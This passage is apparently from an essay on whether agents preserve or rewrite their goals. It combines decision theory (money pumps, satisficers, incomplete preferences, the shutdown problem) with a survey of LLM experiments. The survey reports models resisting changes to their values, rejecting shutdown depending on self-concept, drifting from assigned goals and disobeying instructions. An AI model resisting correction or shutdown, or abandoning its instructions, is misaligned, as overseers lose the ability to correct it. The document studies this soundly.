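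Some people knowingly choose another goal over happiness. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses Sylvester, who has organised his ends to maximise utility but gives up his happiness for poetry. Piper uses him to argue that people can't always trade off their ends as the model requires. Someone who discards an end for the sake of utility may still long for it and regret giving it up, so Sylvester might not be happy if he gave up poetry for happiness. An agent that could edit itself could delete the longing, but that would be the same kind of edit as the biologist's.

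### Wanting one's wants to be met

The first commenter had the third kind of happiness in mind, and added that everything else an agent wants then becomes instrumental to it.

A wish like this gets its content from the agent's other goals. Suppose that an agent has goals A and B, measures each from 0 to 1, and has a third goal, H, which is to have all three of its goals met on average. If A stands at 0.8 and B at 0.4, then

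$$H = \frac{0.8 + 0.4 + H}{3}$$

so H is 0.6, the average of A and B. Now take A and B away. The equation becomes $H = H$, which is true of any number. The agent's one remaining goal can't tell a good day from a bad one. It is in the position of two friends who each want only to eat wherever the other would like to eat, and who may be standing on the pavement for some time.

The commenter could reply that real agents always have other goals, but the agent would have to want at least some of them for their own sake. If it wants A and B only as means to happiness, it has no reason to pursue them unless they make it happy, and on this account only meeting them would make it happy. As Schmidtz puts it, if we didn't care about our ends independently, there would be nothing in achieving them to be happy about. So happiness isn't the agent's only terminal goal, and the agent needs some reason not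 to change the others.

### Ends that consist in acquiring other ends

Schmidtz gives probably the best defence of goals that refer to other goals. He calls an end *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, who as a teenager wants to settle on a career but has no idea what she wants to do. She decides to become a surgeon. Her earlier goal was not about surgery, but it had definite content and she could achieve it.

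Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so she need not want to be a surgeon only as a means to having a career. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career, but may now pursue it for its own sake. He says the same of his own writing. Learning to love it may have helped him get a university job, but that hardly means he would stop wanting to write when he retired.

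This solves the puzzle about content, since a person can want to acquire goals without already having them. But Kate achieves the goal of settling on a career once she becomes a surgeon, and then has nothing left to do about it unless she comes to reject surgery. She may still value having a career, much as Schmidtz values his parked car but goes after it only if the brake fails and it starts to roll downhill. Her goal of settling on a career lapses because it fits perfectly with the goal that follows it.

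Schmidtz thinks there may also be an overarching maieutic end, which is to find things to live for. This end can persist because people can nearly always have somewhat more to live for. It also gives an agent a reason not to rewrite its goals as the hedonistic agent does, because a goal that every outcome satisfies would leave the agent with nothing to do. An agent that wanted something to live for would therefore refuse the free million points. Schmidtz points out that people who build model ships want the work to be delicate and difficult, and that there would be no point in building a ship that took only a moment to assemble.

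An agent that wants something to live for wouldn't necessarily keep making paperclips. If building bridges offered a better challenge, it would have a reason to switch. Wanting something to live for can also conflict with particular goals, since a person who takes on too many projects pursues them all half-heartedly and has less to live for.

On Schmidtz's account, devotion protects a particular goal. For example, Kate marries partly because she wants someone to share her life with, and comes to love her husband for his own sake. When he dies in a car accident, her devotion no longer gives her someone to live for. If her devotion were only a means to having someone to live for, she should drop it and look for somebody else. She can't, because she cares about him in particular. An agent that could edit itself would be able to drop its devotion, but if it cared about someone as Kate cares about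 her husband, it would have a reason not to.

Schmidtz gives some support to the no-conflict argument's assumption that goals stay in place by default. He thinks we don't need a reason to have ends we simply find ourselves with, such as survival, but we do need one to reject them. Happiness could plausibly be such an end.

But Schmidtz also thinks that people may not finish with the ends they started with. A desire for happiness can drive someone to look for things to care about, and he compares such a starting point to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. If a student says that all she wants is to be happy, it sounds to him as though she needs something to live for. She will become happy by pursuing other ends rather than happiness itself. The first commenter expected the goal of happiness to stay while other goals came and went, but Schmidtz thinks those other goals can replace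 it.

### Wanting something and being happy to get it

This may seem a strange way to think about happiness, because most people want particular things and are also happy when they get them. An agent could likewise want its present goals met and enjoy meeting them.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser gets one point for each paperclip and another for its happiness about that paperclip, where its happiness depends on the goal it has now. If it would make 1,000 paperclips by keeping the goal and none after rewriting it, keeping the goal scores 2,000 and rewriting it scores 0, so the agent keeps it. Without the points for happiness, the scores would be 1,000 and 0, and the agent would make the same choice.

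If the agent's happiness depends instead on whatever goal it has at the time, adding happiness makes the paperclip goal less safe. Keeping the goal still scores 2,000, but rewriting it so that every outcome scores 1,000,000 now scores 1,000,000. Unless the agent thinks of padding its scores, it will give up paperclips, even though it wanted them for their own sake and would have kept making them if it had never cared about being happy.

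A father whose daughter is ill wants her to recover, and knows he will be happy if she does. Someone offers him a pill that would make him just as happy whether she recovers or not, but would remove his wish to look after her. He turns it down. He would turn it down even if he expected to feel little either way, because he would still want her to recover. If he cared only about being happy, he would take the pill.

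## Whether agents would turn themselves into utility maximisers

The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange also predicted that an agent that isn't a utility maximiser would probably turn itself into one "for consistency". Here "utility maximiser" has to describe how an agent chooses, since an agent can be consistent without wanting a high score. The commenter gave no argument for the prediction, but a well-known one already existed. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement would remove an agent's irrationalities and vulnerabilities, so that very different systems would all end up choosing like the rational agents of economic theory.

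### An agent that goes round in circles

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent runs a space telescope with 99 units of fuel. It prefers looking at Mars to Jupiter, Jupiter to Saturn, and Saturn to Mars, and it will spend a unit of fuel to turn the telescope to a planet it prefers. It starts on Mars, turns to Saturn, then to Jupiter, then back to Mars. After 33 circuits it is looking at Mars again and has no fuel left.

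Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because in the usual version a trader collects a payment at every step. The telescope example has no trader, but Self-Aware Systems counts a system as exploited whenever it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

No utility function fits these preferences, since Mars would need a higher number than Jupiter, Jupiter a higher number than Saturn, and Saturn a higher number than Mars. An agent with a utility function can't get into this loop, so the telescope's agent seems to have a good reason to give itself one. It could do so by reversing any one of its three preferences.

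| Preference it reverses | Where the telescope ends up | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn over Mars | Mars | 99 |
| Mars over Jupiter | Jupiter | 98 |
| Jupiter over Saturn | Saturn | 98 |

Ending on Mars with 99 units is clearly better than ending there with none, so the agent should prefer the edit in the top row to no edit. But it would rather end on Saturn with 98 units than on Mars with 99, and it prefers Jupiter to Saturn and Mars to Jupiter. Its present preferences give it a reason to become consistent, but because they are cyclic, they don't determine which edit it should choose.

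The circuits waste fuel only if the agent doesn't value variety. If it wanted to photograph each planet in turn, the circuits served its goal, and a utility function that depended on what it had just been looking at could describe its choices perfectly.

### Agents that settle for enough

A *satisficer* is an AI that accepts any option that is good enough. For example, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips would be satisfied once it was 90% sure that it had made ten. It might seem safer than a maximiser, because it wouldn't try to make as many paperclips as possible.

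Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has a very easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \geq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

because the maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong sets aside cases in which other agents punish maximisers.) If the satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its target, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self.

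This shows only that a satisficer would not object to the change, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. A commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

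Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 + \frac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$ paperclips, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 + \frac{1}{2} \times 10 = 9$, so she rewrites herself as one. If her target had been 8.5, she could have remained a satisficer.

She could also have avoided the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. "Turn down the 9" would meet her target. Armstrong accepted this, and took it to mean that a satisficer who chose strategies this way would often already behave like a maximiser.

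Several commenters objected that the result depends on how one defines a satisficer. Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips up to 9 and ignores the rest, and the agent can have either 9 paperclips for certain or a 10% chance of 1,000. A paperclip maximiser would gamble, because the gamble yields 100 paperclips on average. Under the capped function, the gamble is worth 0.9 and the certain paperclips are worth 9, so this agent would not want to become a paperclip maximiser, although it already maximises its own capped function. Armstrong replied that the disagreement was about words, since satisficers under one definition tend to become maximisers and those under the other already are.

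Armstrong had also tried requiring the satisficer never to let its expected utility fall below the target again after reaching it. This didn't work, because the satisficer could then blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving any evidence that would lower its expected utility.

### What it takes to have a utility function

Circular preferences are only one way an agent can fail to be a utility maximiser. In the theorem people usually cite, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The options X, Y and Z in these conditions can be certain outcomes or gambles.

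| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (otherwise Z) |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse |

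The theorem is not about wasting resources. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the results that AI safety writers cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. He found that none of them supports the claim. Dutch book arguments, for example, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley thinks the mistake probably began with Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and continuity.

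Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it will choose something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. A utility function can't represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher utility than the album.

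### Refusing to go backwards

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still lose money. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers it the album in exchange for both. It has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg, but not the dollar, in exchange for the album. Again it has no preference, so it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg and a dollar poorer.

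The telescope's preferences make it go round its circuit, but this agent's preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

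Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

1. The agent goes on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A.
2. Suppose the policy then forced it to act against a preference. For example, B is worse than A, so the policy rules out B, but the agent prefers B to C.
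3. Then A is better than B and B is better than C, so A is better than C.
4. Both B and C are therefore worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

An agent that lacks foresight may be unable to follow the policy. If a fire destroys the album and the trader then offers only the egg or nothing, both options are worse than the egg and dollar the agent gave up, so whatever it chooses breaks the policy. But an agent with complete preferences could also have lost the album to the fire.

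One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch between states of the world, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed, but replied that the theorem rules out only circular preferences. As the critic had acknowledged, it assumes that the agent's preferences have no gaps, because an agent with gaps wouldn't have a price for every switch.

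It is also hard to defend continuity by appealing to sure losses. A hospital AI might always pay a penny to remove a risk of a fatal fire, however small the risk. No finite utility for the fire fits this behaviour, because any finite utility would make some risks too small to be worth a penny to remove. But the hospital gets a slightly safer building for every penny, so it never pays for nothing.

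### Two people and one pizza

An agent with gaps in its preferences might still miss out on gains even if it avoids losses. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it will, and that it can do better by its original preferences if it fills the gaps. Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences four years earlier but changed his mind.

In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. John scores mushroom 2, anchovy 1 and pepperoni 3. David scores mushroom 1, anchovy 3 and pepperoni 2. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. A single agent would have the same preferences if it had two parts that scored the pizzas this way and each part could veto a change.

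In a simplified version, the pair are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, somebody offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, somebody offers them pepperoni. They could adopt any of four plans.

| Plan | What they end up with | David's expected score | John's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2.0 | 1.5 |
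| Accept both swaps | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | All anchovy | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

While both hold vetoes, the pair refuse both swaps, because John won't trade mushroom for anchovy and David won't trade anchovy for pepperoni. But each would gain 0.5 from a contract in which both give up their vetoes. After they sign, the pair rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which leaves no gap in their preferences.

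The contract has to be fair. When they start with anchovy 80% of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's score from 2.6 to 2.2, because he loses anchovy far more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David give up his veto with a probability of only one in four. The pair then still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%, which raises both their scores by 0.2.

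Wentworth and Lorell list some weaknesses in their argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract, which is odd. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, so that no contract looks good to both. But the agent may not need to sign anything, because a designer or a training process could fill the gaps in its preferences.

### Choosing a plan instead

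Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that an agent can collect these gains and keep the gaps in its preferences. Refusing both swaps is the only plan in the table that is worse for both John and David than another plan. The pair could rule it out, pick any of the other three and stick to it, without deciding whether anchovy is better than pepperoni.

Under Petersen's general rule, the agent picks a plan that is acceptable to it now and that was not worse at any earlier point than another of the currently acceptable plans. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and plans by working backwards from the possible outcomes will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

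But the pair may now look as though they have complete preferences, because an observer who saw them accept both swaps couldn't tell them apart from a maximiser that adds up the two scores. Petersen uses the word *trammelling* for the worry that an agent's choices will gradually make its preferences complete in this way. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but going to the water would have been just as acceptable.

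The comparison works less well when the agent meets options it had never thought of, because it can't have planned for them. For some of these cases, Petersen proves a permanent limit on how far the gaps can close, which depends on how many options the agent can't rank against each other. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling" by having it happen at the first step.

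The commenter is right that once the pair have chosen a plan that covers everything they will ever face, the gaps in their preferences no longer affect what they do. But Petersen is also right that nothing in their preferences favoured that plan over the other two, so nobody could predict which plan they will choose from their preferences alone.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful and still let people shut them down. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have a reason to remove the incompleteness that made it safe.

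### How hard losses push

Being vulnerable to a money pump does an agent no harm if nobody exploits it. To pump money out of an agent, a trader has to know its preferences, have the right things to offer, and want to exploit it. Most swindlers find it easier to lie, and a perfectly consistent agent can still believe a lie. Becoming consistent also takes computing power, which the agent could use to learn to spot swindlers instead.

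Some successful organisations have preferences that go in circles. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for a new office. From best to worst, one ranks the options Leeds, Hull, York, another ranks them Hull, York, Leeds, and the third ranks them York, Leeds, Hull. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to Hull, Hull to York, and York to Leeds. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because having circular preferences rarely does them much harm.

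Grace (2021) takes a middle position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and thinking in terms of a force is probably right. The telescope's agent has a strong reason to change because it loses fuel on every turn, while the egg's owner has almost no reason to change if it can remember what it has turned down. The first commenter's "probably" is therefore reasonable for agents that keep running into circular preferences, but much less so for agents with gaps in their preferences.

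### What becoming consistent does to an agent's goals

When the pair fill their gap, they keep both goals and decide how much weight each gets, which their original preferences don't determine. Accepting both swaps is the best plan whether David's score gets 40% or 60% of the weight, and adopting either weighting would be better than refusing both swaps.

The change is harder to undo than to make. Suppose they complete their preferences by averaging the two scores. Accepting both swaps now scores 2.25, and each single swap scores 2.0. If they reopened the gap and picked one of the three plans at random, they would expect about 2.08, so they would rather leave it closed. Before the change, they had no objection to the single swaps. An agent with gaps in its preferences may therefore not much mind some changes to its goals, but become protective of its goals once it has closed the gaps.

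The agent becomes a maximiser to avoid losing fuel, pizza or paperclips that it already cares about, so maximising is an instrumental goal on the usual definition, not something the agent wants for its own sake. The commenter's reason, consistency, is also instrumental. If the game-show host later offered Sally 11 paperclips to go back to being a satisficer, she would take them.

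## How AI models treat changes to their goals and conflicts between them

Hardly any experiment has tested an AI that could rewrite its own goals. The AIs studied are large language models, and developers normally change these models' values by training them. Most of the evidence is therefore about models' stated preferences, or about whether they stick to a goal they were given. Only a few experiments let a model edit its own instructions or software.

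These positions lead to different predictions about AI models. If agents judge changes by their present goals, models should object to having their values changed, and object more to bigger changes. If goals last because they don't conflict with other goals, the values that conflict with a model's other values should be the first to change. Neither prediction follows from the timing argument, which is only that an agent could drop a goal without being irrational.

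### Whether models object to having their values changed

In December 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues published a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) summarise the finding as showing that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt has told them to. This favours the standard account, because the model did more than express a preference. But the behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model cares about what its values will lead to or simply dislikes being changed.

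Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the same attitude in a larger group of models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They then added futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They define the severity of a reversal as

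$$\Delta(o_1, o_2) = |U(o_1) - U(o_2)|$$

Suppose a model gives 90 points to a world without malaria and 10 to a world full of it. Reversing that preference has a severity of 80, the difference between the two scores. If the model gives a parrot 12 points and a goldfish 11, reversing that preference has a severity of 1. On the standard account, severity is the right thing to measure because it is exactly how much the model loses, by its present utility function, if it later has to choose between the two outcomes with its preference reversed.

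For each model, Mazeika and colleagues calculated the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model gave to that future. The correlation was lower in larger models, so they were more opposed to severe reversals. The standard account predicts this result, which also fits the first commenter's view that new goals can be undesirable to different degrees. The result isn't evidence for or against the no-conflict argument, because the experiment didn't compare preferences that conflict with a model's other preferences to preferences that don't.

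The models were only answering questions, though, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A model could say it opposes a change and still do nothing to prevent it.

The same study bears on whether agents become utility maximisers. Circular preferences were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models became consistent because of how developers built and trained them, not because they chose to. The study's two-option questions also allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so indifference would look the same as a gap in the model's preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

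### What a model takes itself to be

A model's resistance may depend on how it has learned to describe itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models to use "I" for different things: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process, the family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges that described what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

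Hao and Ho then told each version that a maintainer wanted to end one of these five things, and asked whether it approved. The change would not affect the model's performance. In a second test, the model had to choose which things to carry over to a new deployment. They sampled 64 answers for each scenario and version, and compared them with answers from the original models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting an end to it (percentage points) | Rise in ranking it first to keep (percentage points) |
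|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 74 |
| Running process | 52 | 45 |
| Model family | 27 | 55 |
| Goal | 8 | 46 |
| Preferences | 24 | 4 |

(A process can't move to a new deployment, so the second test offered its stored context instead. For the model family, it offered an archive of earlier versions.)

The models didn't become more protective in general. In 14 of 20 cases, they became less likely to reject an end to something they didn't identify with. This pattern is hard to explain by conflict between goals, because the scenarios held everything else constant and the training added no new goals.

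On the standard account, an agent that cares about its goal doesn't need to survive as long as something else will pursue that goal. The versions that identified with their goal behaved much as this account would expect. When a maintainer proposed to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy, they approved 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. When the replacement was an unrelated model, they approved only 52% of the time. But these versions had been trained to regard any system with the same objective as themselves, so they may just have been applying that definition.

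This supports a rival explanation of all these results, that models repeat what they have read about AI. Their training text includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off and articles arguing that an AI would protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is also why the values of larger models resemble each other. Hao and Ho's experiment shows that a small amount of purely descriptive text can change what a model chooses to protect.

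If models object to changes to their goals only because they have read that AIs resist such changes, their objections are weak evidence for Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs of almost any design would protect their goals. An AI trained only on chess games might have no such objection. But resistance learned from reading would still be a problem for anyone trying to correct a model.

### Sticking to an assigned goal

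Arike and colleagues studied *goal drift*, in which a model gradually departs from a goal it was given. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

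For this part of the experiment, they measured drift as

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the model puts into stocks that suit its goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. A model that goes from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each version 20 times with different random details.

Every model drifted whether its goal was profit or low emissions, so the models didn't drift only towards a goal they already preferred. With a simple prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding a reminder that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are values that developers train into models. This somewhat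 supports the idea that a goal is at risk when it conflicts with something the agent values more.

Another version of the experiment tested whether an instrumental goal can become a terminal one, as Ngo thinks often happens in people. The prompt told the model to make profits first, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch once the fund had grown large enough. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after pursuing profits for longer. They were especially likely to keep the high-emission stocks they already owned.

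This may have been closer to habit than to hardening. Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, so that the models had no record of pursuing profits. The more random strings there were, the more the models drifted afterwards. Apparently they were copying whatever pattern their previous replies had, and hadn't come to value profit. Arike and colleagues regard this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

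Newer models do better at the original task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or versions on it, with ten runs in each setting. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps under pressure. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

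Menon and colleagues also had models maximise profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

In one test, Qwen kept pursuing its old goal after someone tried to replace it, which seems to support the standard account. In the other, it picked up GPT-4o mini's drift and failed to protect its assigned goal. Copying whatever came earlier would explain both results, while goal preservation would explain only the first. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that kept pursuing their old goals had chosen to ignore the new prompt or had failed to notice it.

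### When an instruction conflicts with a trained value

A better test of the no-conflict argument pits a model's instructions against values it already has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models that write software: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Each run had 12 coding tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction told the model to send out user records without anonymising them, to make the data more useful. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The study used three pairs of values, with ten runs for each model in each condition.

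GPT-5 mini and Haiku often disobeyed an instruction to put usefulness before privacy when the comments argued for privacy, but they hardly ever disobeyed the opposite instruction when the comments argued for usefulness. GPT-5 mini disobeyed most when its instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it disobeyed in every run. Haiku and Grok rarely disobeyed in that setting.

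Conflict alone doesn't explain this pattern. The conflict between usefulness and privacy involves both values equally, so we can't use it to predict which one will lose. If the no-conflict argument were right, privacy should be at risk too. How strongly the model holds each value is a better predictor, at least for GPT-5 mini and Haiku.

Conflict alone was also usually not enough to make Haiku disobey. It rarely did so unless the comments put pressure on it, even though the instruction conflicted with privacy or security either way. Some comments also contained apparent new information. One claimed that outside auditors had flagged the practice as critical, that the company's lawyers had warned of major fines, and that the practice was now banned. A model that believed this might reasonably conclude that its instruction was out of date and that its employer would want it to disobey. That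 would be a change of belief, not of goal, like learning that the sister is allergic to penicillin.

The models may still have the goal of following their instruction even though they stopped obeying it, just as an agent that always chooses chess can still value checkers. An experimenter could test this by removing the comments after the ninth task and seeing whether a model starts obeying again.

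Grok is an exception. It drifted most clearly away from privacy, when the comments argued that the full records would be more useful. A separate AI judge, which looked only for deliberate disobedience, also found it in these runs. Saebo and colleagues think Grok may have had weaker safety training. If so, the value a model drifts from depends on its training, and some models may drift from privacy even though most hold it strongly.

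An experiment by Menon and colleagues also suggests that models don't always abandon an instruction when it conflicts with their trained values. They told models to manage the queue in a simulated emergency room by putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models still followed the original instruction, although it presumably conflicts with their trained values more sharply than an instruction about anonymising records does. The evidence is weak because there were only five runs per setting.

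### Models that edit their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested something closer to self-modification by giving six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt the draft, reject it or declare itself finished. Stroganov did three runs for each combination of model and task, or 54 in all. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

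| What the model was asked to do | Runs in which it decided to stop | Share of its prompts that mentioned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it liked | 15 of 18 | 72% |
| Make itself happier | 9 of 18 | 31% |
| Make itself better | 7 of 18 | 99% |

In the 18 runs with no assigned task (first row), no model explicitly pursued happiness, which the first commenter predicted would probably end up as a terminal goal. The models mostly wrote down values such as honesty, curiosity and helpfulness.

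The second row is some evidence against the claim that happiness conflicts with nothing. When models tried to make themselves happier, most stopped mentioning the people they were supposed to serve. One of GPT-4o's prompts began with the statement that, as an AI, it didn't feel emotions as humans do, and by the end had become a meditation on joy and "the boundless dance of existence". Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." But leaving the user out of a prompt doesn't prove that the model has become less helpful, and Sonnet found no loss of ability when it tested the eight-word version itself.

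The models also interpreted the goal of becoming happier very differently. GPT-5.1 kept giving itself permission to feel content, and one of its prompts grew to more than 2,800 words. Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of characters for itself, each of which criticized the one before. Neither model ever decided it was happy enough to stop. This is some evidence that a vague goal can last while its content keeps changing, as Richardson's account of reasoning about ends would suggest.

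Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, which seems to support goal preservation. However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after including them in an earlier version. This seems to have happened because the Claude models shortened their prompts and GPT-4o and Gemini kept replacing old wording, not because the goals conflicted. A model could also keep a value without naming it. GPT-4o rarely wrote "honest", but often told itself to be accurate and transparent.

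A simpler possible explanation for why certain values kept coming back is that the models could rewrite their prompts but not their weights. A value that came from training would survive its removal from the prompt. After the runs, Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without letting them edit anything. The final prompts that each model had written were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, which fits this explanation.

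Some of the edits changed very little. When Stroganov compared answers before and after 20 of GPT-4o's supposed improvements, the model couldn't reliably tell which was better for any of them, although it had been confident enough to adopt them all. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts and always stopped by itself, usually within three versions. It mostly explained that it had found no evidence that another change would help, so this behavior isn't clear evidence that it was protecting its values.

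In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave values to an agent that repeatedly improved a program. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and worked on six tasks, such as fitting circles into a square. Its instructions gave it one of four sets of values, such as boldness and change or caution and tradition, and some agents got no values. They did ten runs of 15 sessions for each set of values on each task. They restored the original values before every session, so the agent couldn't change them.

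Agents told to be bold scored higher overall than agents given no values, and agents told to be cautious scored lower. In a separate variation, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values. The differences in performance narrowed, as the best performers got worse and the worst got better.

This result doesn't fully fit any of the positions. If the agents had judged each revision by the values they had been given, those values and their effects should mostly have lasted. If they had treated the values only as a means to a high score, the bold agents would have had no reason to make a revision that lowered their score, unless they misjudged its effect. All the agents may have drifted back towards the dispositions Claude Opus 5 already had from training. Performance is only an indirect sign of this, since two agents can get similar scores with quite different values.

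### Agents that rewrite their own software

Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, other agents rewrite the code that runs them, but they usually rely on evidence rather than proof that a change helps. For example, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own source code. An agent can learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from how an agent with a different ancestry handled the same task. The aim throughout is to get better at coding, and the researchers choose it.

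Researchers working on self-improving agents normally fix the objective from outside. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that recent systems search for improvements in different ways but all rely on evidence from tasks. It proposes a system that judges each new version of an agent by reasoning about its code instead of running it on those tasks. This changes how the agent searches for improvements, but the objective is still to get better at coding.

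*PRECEPT* (2026), which is about making agents write more secure code, states the division explicitly. It splits an agent into a fixed part and a part $B$ that learning may change, such as its memories, instructions or weights. After each round of experience $E_t$, a learning procedure $L$ produces the next version:

$$B_{t+1} = L(B_t, E_t)$$

The procedure looks for the $B$ that maximises a score $J$. Because a program that rejected every input would pass the security tests, $J$ counts code as secure only if it also works. The researchers define $J$, and the update does not change it. An agent could therefore replace every instruction in $B$ and still be scored by $J$.

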